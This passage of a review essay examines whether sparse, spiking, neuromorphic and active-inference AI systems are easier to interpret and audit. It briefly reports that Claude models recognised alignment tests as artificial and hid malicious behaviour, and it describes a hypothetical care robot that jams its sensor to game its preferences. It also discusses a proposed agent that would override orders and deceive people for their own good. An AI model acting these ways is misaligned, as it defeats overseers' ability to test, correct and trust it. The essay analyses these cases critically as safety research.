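*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, which isn't true of the conventional models it used for comparison. Someone would still have to combine those explanations to work out what the model will do, and would face Byrnes's problem of having millions of entries to read.

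The main obstacle to using sparse transformers is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as conventional models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a conventional one, with "bridges" that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's internal representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change, the conventional model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

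### A workspace that nobody designed

Conventional models may also have more readable structure than their wiring suggests. Global workspace theory holds that a brain runs many specialised processes in parallel outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read from. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something with the same function in Anthropic's Claude models, which have no such workspace built in.

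For each token in the model's vocabulary, their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction in a layer's activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. It averages this effect over a thousand varied prompts to separate the model's general tendency to produce a token from the influence of a particular sentence. Applied to the activity at a given moment, the lens produces a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to produce but may never write.

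Gurnee and colleagues then replaced Claude's representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a passage in Spanish. When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello. But when it continued the passage, it wrote in Spanish. Although these representations account for less than 10% of the variance in any layer's activity, suppressing them more broadly impaired the model's more complex reasoning while leaving it fluent. They therefore seem to matter more for deliberate tasks than for automatic ones.

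This could be useful for safety. When the researchers gave the model fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in its workspace, even when its reply might not mention them. In some alignment tests, the workspace showed that the model recognised the test as artificial, and ablating that recognition could bring out hidden malicious behaviour.

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from another developer. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a space of this kind, but takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. He expects the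 lens to miss important things and produce false positives, so he would use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, think Claude's workspace functions much like the one the theory describes but is built differently. The theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long fibres, whereas Claude's workspace is spread over ordinary units that also carry other information. Patrick Butlin and his co-authors note that nobody has shown that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. So a researcher can read and change part of this model's reasoning even though its connections are neither sparse nor local and it has no clear modules. Its activity is sparse, however, since only a few of the lens's directions are strongly active at any moment.

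Dehaene and Naccache's theory also counts against the idea that brains reason locally. It holds that deliberate thought, which a safety inspector would most want to read, depends on long-distance connections that broadcast information across the cortex. Neuroscience helped here by telling researchers what to look for in an existing model. Mineault and colleagues proposed this use of neuroscience separately from building brain-like architectures.

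### Biology or sparsity?

In small circuits, sparsity seems to account for most of the gain in interpretability. It produced most of BIMT's improvement in Nainani's test, and in Gao's transformers it was enough, without any spatial layout, to yield explanations that predicted new mistakes. Nervous systems are also sparse, so one could count this as a success for biology, although engineers could have arrived at sparse weights from the problem of superposition alone, as Gao and colleagues did.

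Locality might still make larger networks easier to interpret than sparsity alone does, and a fair test would be relatively easy to design. Researchers could train two sparse transformers with the same number of nonzero weights, one of them with a penalty on longer connections, and enlarge the weaker one until both predicted text equally well. They could then compare the size of the circuits and how well people's explanations predicted each model's mistakes.

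Even if the local model were no easier to explain, it might run more efficiently. Graphics processors run Gao's models inefficiently, partly because the few nonzero weights are scattered irregularly through large tables of zeros. Short connections would group many of those weights into compact blocks, which these processors handle much better.

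## Are spiking networks and neuromorphic chips easier or harder to explain?

Sparse connections limit which units can affect one another. Spiking networks can also be sparse in time, with most units silent at most moments. A decision can then be fully recorded as a list of spikes, each with a unit and a time. In principle, someone could trace the output spikes that settled the answer back to particular input spikes. In a conventional network, by contrast, many units may each contribute a little to every answer.

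But a list of events doesn't show what caused each one. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 1 and three spikes worth 0.6 each arrive together. Removing any one of them leaves a total of 1.2, so the unit still fires. Testing the spikes one at a time would therefore make each seem irrelevant, although the unit would have been silent without them. A unit may also fire only because an inhibitory spike didn't arrive, and the list has no entry for that.

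Spikes also interfere with the gradient, which many explanations of conventional networks use to measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. A slight change in a spiking unit's voltage usually has no effect on its output, but at the threshold it has a large one. To train spiking networks, engineers often calculate surrogate gradients, which treat the threshold as a smooth slope. An explanation that uses surrogate gradients partly describes the smoothed network rather than the one that made the decision.

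### Scoring spikes and silences

Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, avoided gradients with a method called the Spike Activation Map. It gives each unit a score at time t:

N(t) = Σ exp(−γ(t − t′))

The sum covers the unit's earlier spikes, t′ is the time of each, and γ sets how quickly old spikes stop counting. A unit that has just fired several times scores highly, because closely spaced spikes are more likely to make the next unit fire. The method produces a heatmap by adding up, at each position in the image, the scores of the units firing at that moment.

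Kim and Panda's heatmaps show where the spiking network is active but not why it chose one answer over another, because the calculation uses neither the answer nor the connection weights. They judged the maps by how closely they resembled those made for a conventional network with Grad-CAM, an established gradient method. This is weak evidence that the maps are faithful, because a faithful map should look different if the spiking network relied on different parts of the image.

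Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, tested attribution maps more directly by altering pixels and spikes and measuring the effect on the network. They report that surrogate gradients, despite their flaws, identified influential inputs better than the existing methods for trained spiking networks, and that how images were converted into spikes noticeably affected which inputs mattered most.

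In *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues (2023) added weights and the times when neurons don't fire to the calculation. Their method, Temporal Spike Attribution, explains networks that read a series of sensor signals. One task was to work out what a person at home was doing from sensors on things such as the bed and the toaster.

For example, suppose a toaster sensor and a bathroom sensor connect directly to an output for "breakfast". The toaster sensor fired at both of the last two time steps, and the bathroom sensor at neither.

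1. Score the spikes as the Spike Activation Map does. If a spike loses half its value per step, the toaster sensor scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.
2. Score the silences negatively, and divide by the number of units in the layer, because one silence usually has less effect than one spike. The bathroom sensor scores −(1 + 0.5)/2 = −0.75.
3. Multiply by the connection weights. If these are 0.8 for the toaster and −0.6 for the bathroom, the results are 1.2 and 0.45. The bathroom's silence counts in favour of breakfast, because a spike there would have counted against it.
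4. Multiply by the probability that the network gives to breakfast. If that is 0.9, the final scores are 1.08 and about 0.41.

For a network with more layers, the method multiplies the weighted scores along each path from a sensor to the output, then adds the results. Repeating this for each time step gives a map of scores by sensor and time. In one case, a network classified breakfast as lunch, and the map showed that a cupboard sensor had counted toward both meals, but more toward lunch.

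To test faithfulness, Nguyen and colleagues divided each input into segments of up to ten seconds and ranked them by score. They then inverted the segments one by one, highest first, by swapping spikes and silence. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for the household task, so lower is better.

| Network | Spike Activation Map | Temporal Spike Attribution, spikes only | Temporal Spike Attribution, with silences |
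|---|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.329 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| Middle | 0.655 | 0.633 | 0.170 |
| Deepest | 0.377 | 0.505 | 0.154 |

In the two deeper networks, adding the weights made no clear improvement, but adding the silences made a large one. The test may exaggerate the gain from silences, because only the version that scores them can pick out a silent sensor and switch it on. This can create an impossible scene, such as someone lying in bed and showering at once, and a network might fail on that input for reasons unrelated to its original decision.

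A second test shuffled the segments that scored exactly zero and checked whether the predictions stayed the same. They almost always did when the method also scored silent segments, but that version probably left few segments with a score of zero to shuffle.

The method also gets worse as networks get deeper. On an artificial task with a known rule, its score in the inversion test worsened from 0.115 for the shallowest network to 0.520 for the deepest. Nguyen and colleagues suspect the cause is repeated multiplication, which can shrink the scores towards zero or scramble their signs. For instance, two silences on the same path multiply to a positive number. The networks were small, and on the household task they averaged only 50 to 52% accuracy across 11 categories. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the maps, and they say the method isn't ready for use.

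Some systems with spiking layers take their explanations from outside those layers. *More than just a heatmap* describes SpikeNet, which classifies brain scans and breast ultrasound images. Its heatmaps come from the last layer of a conventional convolutional network that precedes the spiking part, so they may help a radiologist but reveal nothing about what the spiking part does.

### A separate subnetwork for each class

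Designers can also build a spiking network so that its decisions are easier to trace. Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, did this with the Decomposable Spiking Neural Network, for which they claim "formal explainability". Shared convolutional layers extract features from an image and pass them to a set of small subnetworks, called experts. Each class has its own expert, and the experts have no connections to one another. For each image, training minimises

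loss = log(total activity) − log(activity in the correct expert)

If the correct expert's activity is 8 and the others' activity totals 2, the loss is log(10/8) ≈ 0.22. If the two figures are swapped, the loss is log(10/2) ≈ 1.61. Training therefore concentrates activity in the correct expert and reduces it in the others.

The network reached 98.15% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits with about 272,000 parameters, and 91.7% on Fashion-MNIST's clothing pictures with about 351,000. For both datasets, each expert had two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 units. For CIFAR-10, the network had about 350,000 parameters, with only five units in each hidden layer of an expert. The paper reports 82.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its results but about 66% in its introduction. Fully connected spiking networks with standard training were about equally accurate on all three datasets.

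"Explainable" here means that anyone can see which expert produced the answer. Each expert stands for one class, so knowing that the coat expert won adds little to knowing that the network answered "coat". To find out why the network mistook a shirt for a coat, an auditor would have to explain the inside of the expert and the shared layers before it. In the CIFAR-10 network, the shared layers hold about 144,000 parameters. Bazhenov and colleagues report no formal proof about the network's behaviour and no test of whether knowing the expert helps people predict mistakes.

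Because the experts are separate, engineers can retrain a faulty one without touching the others, or freeze the old ones while they add new ones. When the MNIST network learned the digits in two batches with its old experts frozen, it kept an accuracy of 80 to 90%. A fully connected network with nothing frozen fell to between 20 and 30%. An explanation of a frozen expert also stays correct, although a new expert can fire more strongly and change the final answer.

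The system's traceability does not depend on spikes. Bazhenov and colleagues trained the whole system as a conventional network with smooth activations, then copied the weights into leaky integrate-and-fire units. The conventional version has the same experts and is just as traceable.

### Heating a spiking transformer

Spikes play a larger part in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026). An image transformer divides each image into patches and uses attention to determine which patches receive information from which others. Usually, a function called softmax turns the match scores between patches into proportions that add up to one, such as 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Some spiking transformers use a threshold instead, so each link between patches is either on or off.

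A single on-or-off link is easy to read, but even the tiny transformer in this study had 131,072 of them for every image. It used 64 patches, two blocks, four attention heads per block and four time steps, which gives 64 × 64 × 2 × 4 × 4 links.

Sotero and colleagues therefore score whole patches, with a method called thermal integration. It replaces each threshold with a probability of being on:

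p = σ(βh + c)

Here h is how far the unit's input is above its threshold, σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and c keeps the unit's average rate at its usual level. β is the inverse of temperature, so the unit is hottest at β = 0, where it switches on at random at its usual average rate, whatever its input. As β grows, the unit approaches its normal all-or-nothing behaviour. If c is 0 and h is 0.2, p is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.88 at β = 10 and practically 1 at β = 100.

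The method heats the units belonging to every patch, then cools them one patch at a time in random order. It credits each change in the output to the patch just cooled. In this study, "explainable" means that every patch gets a score and the scores add up exactly to the total change in the output.

The researchers trained the spiking transformer three times on CIFAR-10, reaching an average accuracy of 64.4%, and compared ten explanation methods on 300 images per model. They deleted patches in order of importance, or added them to an image with its patches removed, and measured how the probability of the predicted class changed. They did both with the missing patches black, blurred or grey, making six tests.

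Thermal integration never ranked below fourth. Shapley sampling, which measures a patch's effect by removing patches in many random orders, won every test that used its own kind of replacement patch but fell to sixth or seventh on some of the others. Its maps also depended heavily on the replacement. Maps made with black patches and maps made with blurred ones had a rank correlation of only 0.31, so someone who saw just one could easily trust it too much. Thermal integration doesn't require choosing a replacement, but it is noisy and needs 13,328 runs of the network per image.

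Sotero and colleagues also trained a version without spiking neurons, which reached 60.4%. Thermal integration ranked only eighth out of ten on that version, because much of the information passed through smooth units that the method couldn't heat. This shows that the method suits spiking networks, but not that they are easier to explain. Another result suggests they are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, a standard method, produces scores that should add up to the change in the output. When the researchers applied it to the attention links, the error in that sum was about 0.01% without spiking neurons and 6.5% with them.

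This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing explanations of matched spiking and conventional networks. The match is imperfect because the version without spiking neurons kept the on-or-off attention. The deletion tests are causal, but they change the image rather than the network's internal parts. No people judged the explanations. The Decomposable Spiking Neural Network would suit a better comparison because the same weights exist in both spiking and conventional form. Researchers could show people explanations of both forms and ask them to predict the effect of ablating particular units.

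### Auditing a neuromorphic chip

Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that neuromorphic systems would be harder to audit than conventional ones. They report no experiment of their own. They object to spikes, to learning on the chip and to analogue hardware, but these objections apply to different machines.

The objection to spikes is that their timing makes a network hard to explain. To work out what the network responded to, an auditor might have to match spikes across millions of neurons, with times recorded to the microsecond. This difficulty remains even if the network never changes. Kashif and colleagues doubt that people could read such a record. They would instead study the network as a dynamical system, looking at the states it settles into, which neurons fire together and how large a disturbance it can absorb. An auditor who simulates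 the network can replay a decision as slowly as necessary, so speed is more of a problem when monitoring a chip in use. Recording spikes can slow the chip down, as it did on Loihi 2.

If a chip keeps learning after an audit, the audit may describe a network that no longer exists. Byrnes raised the same problem about brain-like agents. The chip may also learn from whatever its sensors pick up, which makes it hard to document the training data or get people's consent. The European Union's AI Act requires records of design and data for high-risk systems. A conventional network that updated its weights in use would have the same problems, and turning off learning avoids them.

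Where learning has to continue, Kashif and colleagues suggest logging how much of the network changes:

weight-change ratio = connections changed in a period ÷ all connections

Suppose a chip with a million connections normally changes 200 of them between checks, a ratio of 0.02%. If 50,000 change, the ratio rises to 5%, and an operator could restrict the chip until someone finds out whether new conditions or an attacker caused the changes. The ratio doesn't measure how important the changes are, though, and one altered connection could matter more than thousands of tiny adjustments.

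Analogue hardware makes even the current state of a network uncertain. Kashif and colleagues say that analogue updates are hard to record, freeze or reproduce. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek and colleagues, 2026) describes the physical causes in memristors, components that store a connection's strength as electrical conductance. Memristors vary, switch partly at random, and drift over time. Even a small difference can determine whether a unit spikes. In the leaky unit described at the start, two pulses of 0.6 arriving three steps apart brought the voltage to 1.04, just over the threshold of 1. If the connection is 5% weaker on another chip, each pulse adds only 0.57, the voltage reaches 0.99, and the unit stays silent. An explanation that is correct for one chip could therefore be wrong for another.

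The last two objections don't apply to a digital chip with frozen weights, because its stored weights don't drift and an auditor can compare them with the approved version. Such a chip is enough for many practical uses, since engineers can train the network elsewhere and then load it onto the chip.

Regulators also use the amount of computation as a rough sign of risk. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers. Kashif and colleagues argue that this measure misses neuromorphic systems, which compute with spikes. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole chip, which ran a 3-billion-parameter language model faster than an Nvidia graphics processor and used far less energy.

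That example doesn't show a gap in the law, because the threshold counts the computation used to train a model, not to run it. By a common estimate, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model of that size would need more than 500 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations, so it would almost certainly fall below the threshold on any chip. The objection would be stronger for a large general-purpose model that learned through spikes on neuromorphic hardware, but Kashif and colleagues give no example of one. Computing less wouldn't exempt medical devices and cars, the uses that worry them most, because the Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's purpose.

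## Does active inference produce agents whose reasons can be inspected?

In most of the systems described so far, an agent's beliefs and goals are implicit in its connection weights, so researchers have to infer them. An active inference agent stores both explicitly, as probabilities, and uses them to calculate what to do. Active inference grew out of Karl Friston's work in neuroscience. It holds that a creature can reduce the gap between what it expects and what it senses either by changing its beliefs, through perception, or by changing the world, through action. If engineers can build useful agents this way, people might be able to find out why an agent acted just by reading its stored probabilities.

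### How an active inference agent decides

*Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (Parr and Pezzulo, 2021) describes a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. Either the left or the right arm holds a reward, and the agent doesn't know which. A third arm holds a cue that shows where the reward is. The agent can't leave the left or right arm after entering it, so it gets one try.

The agent's picture of this world, called its generative model, has five main parts:

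- Hidden states are facts that the agent has to infer, such as which arm holds the reward.
- Observations are what it senses, such as the cue.
- The likelihood gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state.
- Transitions give the probability that an action will turn one hidden state into another.
- Preferences give the probability with which each outcome should ideally occur. A reward is simply an outcome with a high preferred probability.

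Suppose the agent starts with even odds on the two arms, and the cue is right 95% of the time. If the cue points left, Bayes's rule raises the agent's belief in the left arm to 95%. In larger models the exact calculation takes too long, so the agent adjusts an approximate belief to minimise variational free energy, which falls as the approximation gets closer to the exact answer.

To act, the agent compares policies, which in active inference are planned sequences of actions. It calculates an expected free energy for each policy and favours the lowest:

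expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ q(o) × ln(q(o)/p(o))

Here q(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows the policy, and p(o) is the probability the agent prefers o to have. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state, so it is high where the sensors are unreliable. Both terms are in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

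For example, a delivery robot might prefer the glasses it carries to arrive intact with probability 0.9. A policy with a predicted probability of 0.8 has a risk of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.04 nats, and one with a predicted probability of 0.5 has a risk of about 0.51. A policy that guaranteed intact glasses would have a risk of ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11, which is worse than the first policy's, because the preferred probability is a set point that the agent can overshoot.

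Now suppose the policy that predicts 0.8 uses a dark corridor, and the one that predicts 0.5 uses a lit but bumpy corridor. In either corridor, the robot's camera has to distinguish two equally likely positions. In the dark it is right half the time, which gives an ambiguity of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. In the light it is right 95% of the time, and the ambiguity is about 0.20. If nothing else is uncertain and the robot has no preference between camera readings, the dark corridor scores 0.044 + 0.693 ≈ 0.74 and the bumpy one 0.511 + 0.199 ≈ 0.71, so the robot takes the bumpy corridor.

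These numbers amount to a reason. The robot chose the bumpy corridor because it could tell its location there, even though it expected to break more glasses. Its owner can also see how to change the decision, because without the ambiguity term the dark corridor would win by 0.04 to 0.51. A reason can be clear but bad, and the owner would probably want to make that change.

### Reading beliefs and asking for reasons

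Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) claim in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* that an explicit generative model, at one level, "dissolves the explainability problem". Its factors have labels, so someone fluent in such models can read each factor's contribution from the structure. They also propose agents that inspect themselves. One layer would choose actions, a second would take the first layer's beliefs as data and control attention, and a third would track where that attention was directed. The agent could then report its reasons, perhaps through a language model that turned its beliefs into sentences. The paper reports no experiment. All seven authors, including Friston, list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops active inference systems.

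Reading an agent's beliefs is much safer than asking the agent to describe them. Parr and Pezzulo's maze agent can answer questions about its moves. If it went to the cue first, its answer is in effect that it didn't know where the reward was and so explored the cue. But it produces this answer by inferring which reason best fits the moves it made. Parr and Pezzulo regard such insight as confabulation, constrained more or less by data, and their agent confabulated when the experiment violated its model's assumptions. These answers are post hoc explanations, by the distinction drawn at the start.

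Using a language model to explain an agent's beliefs adds another source of error. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) found that an agent's beliefs were readable, but language models' accounts of them were fluent and often wrong.

Even the raw probabilities may not fully explain an action. *Active Inference* (2026) traces any unexpected behaviour to the agent's beliefs, preferences or assumptions, on the grounds that the decision mechanism always optimises expected free energy. But agents usually can't evaluate every possible plan. In *JAXbounce*, Kaul, Klar and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a game like Pong. At each step, the agents compared 100 to 400 randomly sampled plans. An agent with sensible beliefs and preferences could still act strangely if the sample contained no good plan,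 so an auditor also needs a record of the plans the agent considered.

### AXIOM

The best-known attempt to apply active inference to harder tasks is AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), an agent that learns simple arcade games from pixels. It uses four mixture models instead of a neural network. A mixture model treats each piece of data as belonging to one of several clusters, and learns what the clusters are like.

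1. The slot model assigns every pixel to an object, using the pixel's colour and position.
2. The identity model groups objects into types by colour and shape, so that AXIOM can apply what it learns about one object to others of the same type.
3. The transition model contains a shared library of simple motions, such as falling and sliding. If the rule for falling lowers an object by 2 units per frame, a ball at height 10 will be at height 8 in the next frame.
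4. The recurrent model predicts which motion will come next and what reward will follow, based on details such as the object's type, its nearest neighbour and the player's action. It can therefore represent the fact that a falling ball bounces when it reaches the paddle.

Each model adds a cluster when no existing cluster fits a new observation well enough. Every 500 frames, AXIOM tries to merge clusters in the recurrent model. For example, if it has lost points when a ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places, merging those events can produce the general rule that it loses points whenever a ball hits the bottom.

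AXIOM plans by simulating possible futures and scoring each one by its expected reward plus the expected information gain about how objects behave. This score is a form of expected free energy.

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten new games, which they wrote with the help of a language model. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The baselines were DreamerV3, which learns a neural model of its world, and BBF, which learns efficiently without such a model. The table gives each agent's average total reward over ten runs and includes a version of AXIOM with no information-gain term.

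| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM, reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 |

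AXIOM beat both baselines in six games, by large margins in Gold and Hunt, and tied with the better baseline in two others. According to the paper, it did at least as well as both in every game, but its averages in Cross and Drive were lower than theirs.

Removing the information-gain term raised the average score in eight of the ten games (last column), which is awkward for active inference, although some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that the term can send the agent towards states that are informative but lose points. The term might still help over a longer game, but within 10,000 steps AXIOM's advantage seems to come mainly from its assumptions about objects.

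AXIOM is also small, with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. On one Nvidia A100 graphics processor, it took 18 milliseconds per step to update its model and 252 to 534 to plan. BBF, which doesn't plan, took 135 milliseconds per step, and DreamerV3 took 1,044. At those speeds, 10,000 steps take AXIOM 45 to 92 minutes, which is two to four times as long as BBF (about 23 minutes) but shorter than DreamerV3 (nearly three hours).

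The games matched AXIOM's model of the world, with single-coloured objects that moved smoothly and interacted only occasionally. Many of AXIOM's authors worked at VERSES, and the company advertises a 60% higher normalised score than DreamerV3's. VERSES also says that an independent laboratory validated the results. The validation report, *Verses' AXIOM* (Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal, 2025), closely reproduced AXIOM's scores, and DreamerV3 again scored higher in Cross and Drive. But Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES, and the report used the same games, left out BBF and didn't test whether anyone could interpret the agent.

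### What AXIOM's internals showed

AXIOM's plans are easy to display because each imagined object has a position, a colour and a shape. Heins and colleagues drew the 32 steps it imagined in Impact, a game in which the player has to hit a ball. They also mapped where on the screen it expected to gain or lose points. A cluster of expected losses lay along the bottom, where the player would miss the ball. In Explode, they saw the agent's expected information gain fall and its expected reward rise as it learned.

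These pictures are mostly illustrations, but one experiment is better evidence. Halfway through a game, the researchers changed the objects' colours. AXIOM treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped and then recovered. The researchers knew that the identity model used both colour and shape, so they made it identify objects by shape alone and match the recoloured ones to their old types, which restored the score. They understood the failure well enough to fix it by changing one part of the system, which is the kind of test mechanistic interpretability requires.

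The design made this failure easy to understand because the researchers had decided in advance which numbers would represent position, colour and shape, rather than having AXIOM learn this. They acknowledge that they engineered its basic assumptions about objects, and hope that future agents will discover such assumptions from data. That would make AXIOM more general, but would also remove the labels that make it readable.

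### When nobody has named the states

In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) want agents to learn the structure of their own models. The researchers seek a family of models that is flexible enough for any natural environment, yet small enough to search, fast to use and interpretable. They recognise that a more flexible family is harder to search. Its models are probably harder to interpret too.

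AXIOM's transition and recurrent models resemble a method that approximates complicated motion with several simple rules. A ball on a pool table needs about five, one for the open table and one for each wall. A single model tracking ten balls jointly might need a rule for each combination, or 5¹⁰ rules, which is nearly ten million. AXIOM avoids this by giving every object the same library of motions and considering only each object's nearest neighbour. This works when objects rarely interact, but it would describe a crowd or an economy poorly.

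Neural networks can represent more complicated relationships, but Da Costa and colleagues say that using them for this purpose would probably make the agent harder to interpret. *JAXbounce* illustrates the trade-off. Kaul and colleagues note there that most active inference agents still work in small, simple environments. Their own agent tracks 15 named quantities, such as the ball's position and speed. To play from images, it relies on a pretrained network that turns pixels into four of those quantities. The layer sizes imply that the version for 64 × 64 images has about 533,000 parameters. An auditor can read the agent's estimate of the ball's position, but not how the network derived it from the pixels. The worm-inspired driving networks had the same problem with their convolutional front end.

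If an agent invented thousands of states for itself, an auditor could still tell from its architecture which numbers were beliefs and which were preferences, how confident the agent was, and how much each state contributed to a decision. A conventional network has no such divisions. But the auditor might learn only that the agent chose a plan because it reduced uncertainty about state 8,417, and would then have to find out what that state represented by changing it and watching the effects. Researchers already do this with features in language models, though with less idea of what role each number plays.

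VERSES has moved on to robots, and its *Active Inference Research* claims superior results on Habitat, a benchmark from Meta, without pre-training. Good performance on Habitat wouldn't show whether an agent's reasons can be inspected. To test that, researchers would need to let an agent learn its own states in an unfamiliar environment, have people label those states, and check whether the labels helped them predict the agent's mistakes.

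### Do ordinary planners offer the same transparency?

Engineers had explicit models of hidden states long before AXIOM. One standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), specifies states, observations, transitions and rewards. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) shows that an active inference agent's generative model has the same structure as a POMDP. An ordinary POMDP planner also keeps explicit probabilities for the hidden states, and its reward function is as easy to read as a list of preferences.

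Active inference agents and ordinary planners differ mainly in how they value information. An ordinary planner gathers information only when that should lead to more reward later, so the value of looking at the cue is included in the plan's total value and not shown separately. Active inference has a separate term for information, which makes it easier to see when an agent is acting to gain it. Engineers can add a similar term to an ordinary planner.

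The best comparison is between AXIOM with and without its information-gain term, although its designers didn't intend it as a test of readability. Without the term, AXIOM plans by expected reward, as an ordinary planner does, and it scored higher in most of the games. It is just as readable, because it still has the same objects, motions and imagined futures. Its transparency therefore comes from the object-based model, not from active inference. Similarly, Raval and colleagues say that any Bayesian filter (a method that updates explicit probabilities as data arrive) would have worked as well in their study as an active inference agent.

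DreamerV3 shows that having a world model isn't enough to make an agent's reasons inspectable, because nobody has named the states in its model. Bayesian designs other than active inference could also be readable if their variables are named. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) gives an agent a model of its observer that mirrors its model of itself, so that it can act in ways the observer will understand. The paper's results on the agent's explanations are preliminary and qualitative.

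### Are readable preferences good ones?

A readable preference can still lead to serious harm. Suppose a care robot's preferences assign probability 0.9 to hearing no sounds of distress. If it comforts a patient, it expects to hear quiet with probability 0.8, through a microphone that is right 95% of the time. Comforting therefore scores 0.044 for risk plus 0.199 for ambiguity, or about 0.24. If the robot instead jams the microphone so that it always registers quiet, the risk is about 0.11, as for the guaranteed glasses, and the ambiguity is zero because a stuck sensor's output is predictable. The robot would jam the microphone because that policy has the lower score.

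Anyone who checked these numbers before using the robot could spot the problem, which is a benefit of explicit preferences. One remedy is to define preferences over states of the world rather than observations, as Da Costa and colleagues do. A robot that preferred the patient to be calm would not lower its risk by jamming the microphone, as long as its beliefs about the patient stayed accurate. But its designers would still have to list everything else that matters to the patient.

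Da Costa and colleagues propose that agents should learn this from people. In active inference, a person's world model contains their preferences, so an agent that inferred the model from what the person saw and did would also learn what they wanted. The paper defines well-being as

well-being = ln P(d)

where P(d) is the probability that a person's own world model gives to what they experience. Harm is the same quantity with the sign reversed. An experience with a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 scores −4.6. An agent is aligned with someone if it behaves as their model says things ideally should.

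This definition makes sense only if P describes what the person wants. If it describes what they predict, an unexpected inheritance could be as harmful as an unexpected burglary. Behaviour often doesn't distinguish what people want from what they predict, just as an animal's return to its nest at dusk doesn't reveal its objective. Active inference offers a partial answer, because an agent that minimises ambiguity has a reason to ask the person what they want.

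Da Costa and colleagues sketch a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human or let one come to harm. Their agent would aim only to keep harm to people low and to reduce its uncertainty about that harm. They expect it to learn to obey orders and protect itself because both would usually help. But it would also override an explicit order if it calculated that people would be better off, and it might deceive them for their own good. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand people well enough. That is sensible, but someone would have to judge when they did, and an agent that overrides orders for people's own good might not accept that judgement.

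Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to represent agents with different world models "remains to be developed", and they warn that an agent could use a good model of someone to manipulate that person.

A small experiment supports that warning. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, had agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly while learning to predict each other. They set how much weight each agent gave to its partner's payoff. When agents gave it no weight, learning to predict their partners produced almost no extra cooperation. Within a single round, defecting scored higher whatever the partner was predicted to do, earning 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. When both agents gave enough weight to each other's payoffs, they cooperated steadily,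 but a selfish agent exploited a partner that gave weight to its payoff.

The same experiment shows why even explicit preferences need testing. The agents' generative models listed preferences over the game's four outcomes, where an inspector would look for their goals, but the list had no influence on what the agents did. A separate module chose their moves using the payoffs directly. An inspector could have discovered this by changing the list and seeing no change in the agents' behavior.

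## Can agents be steered by set points and brain-like drives?

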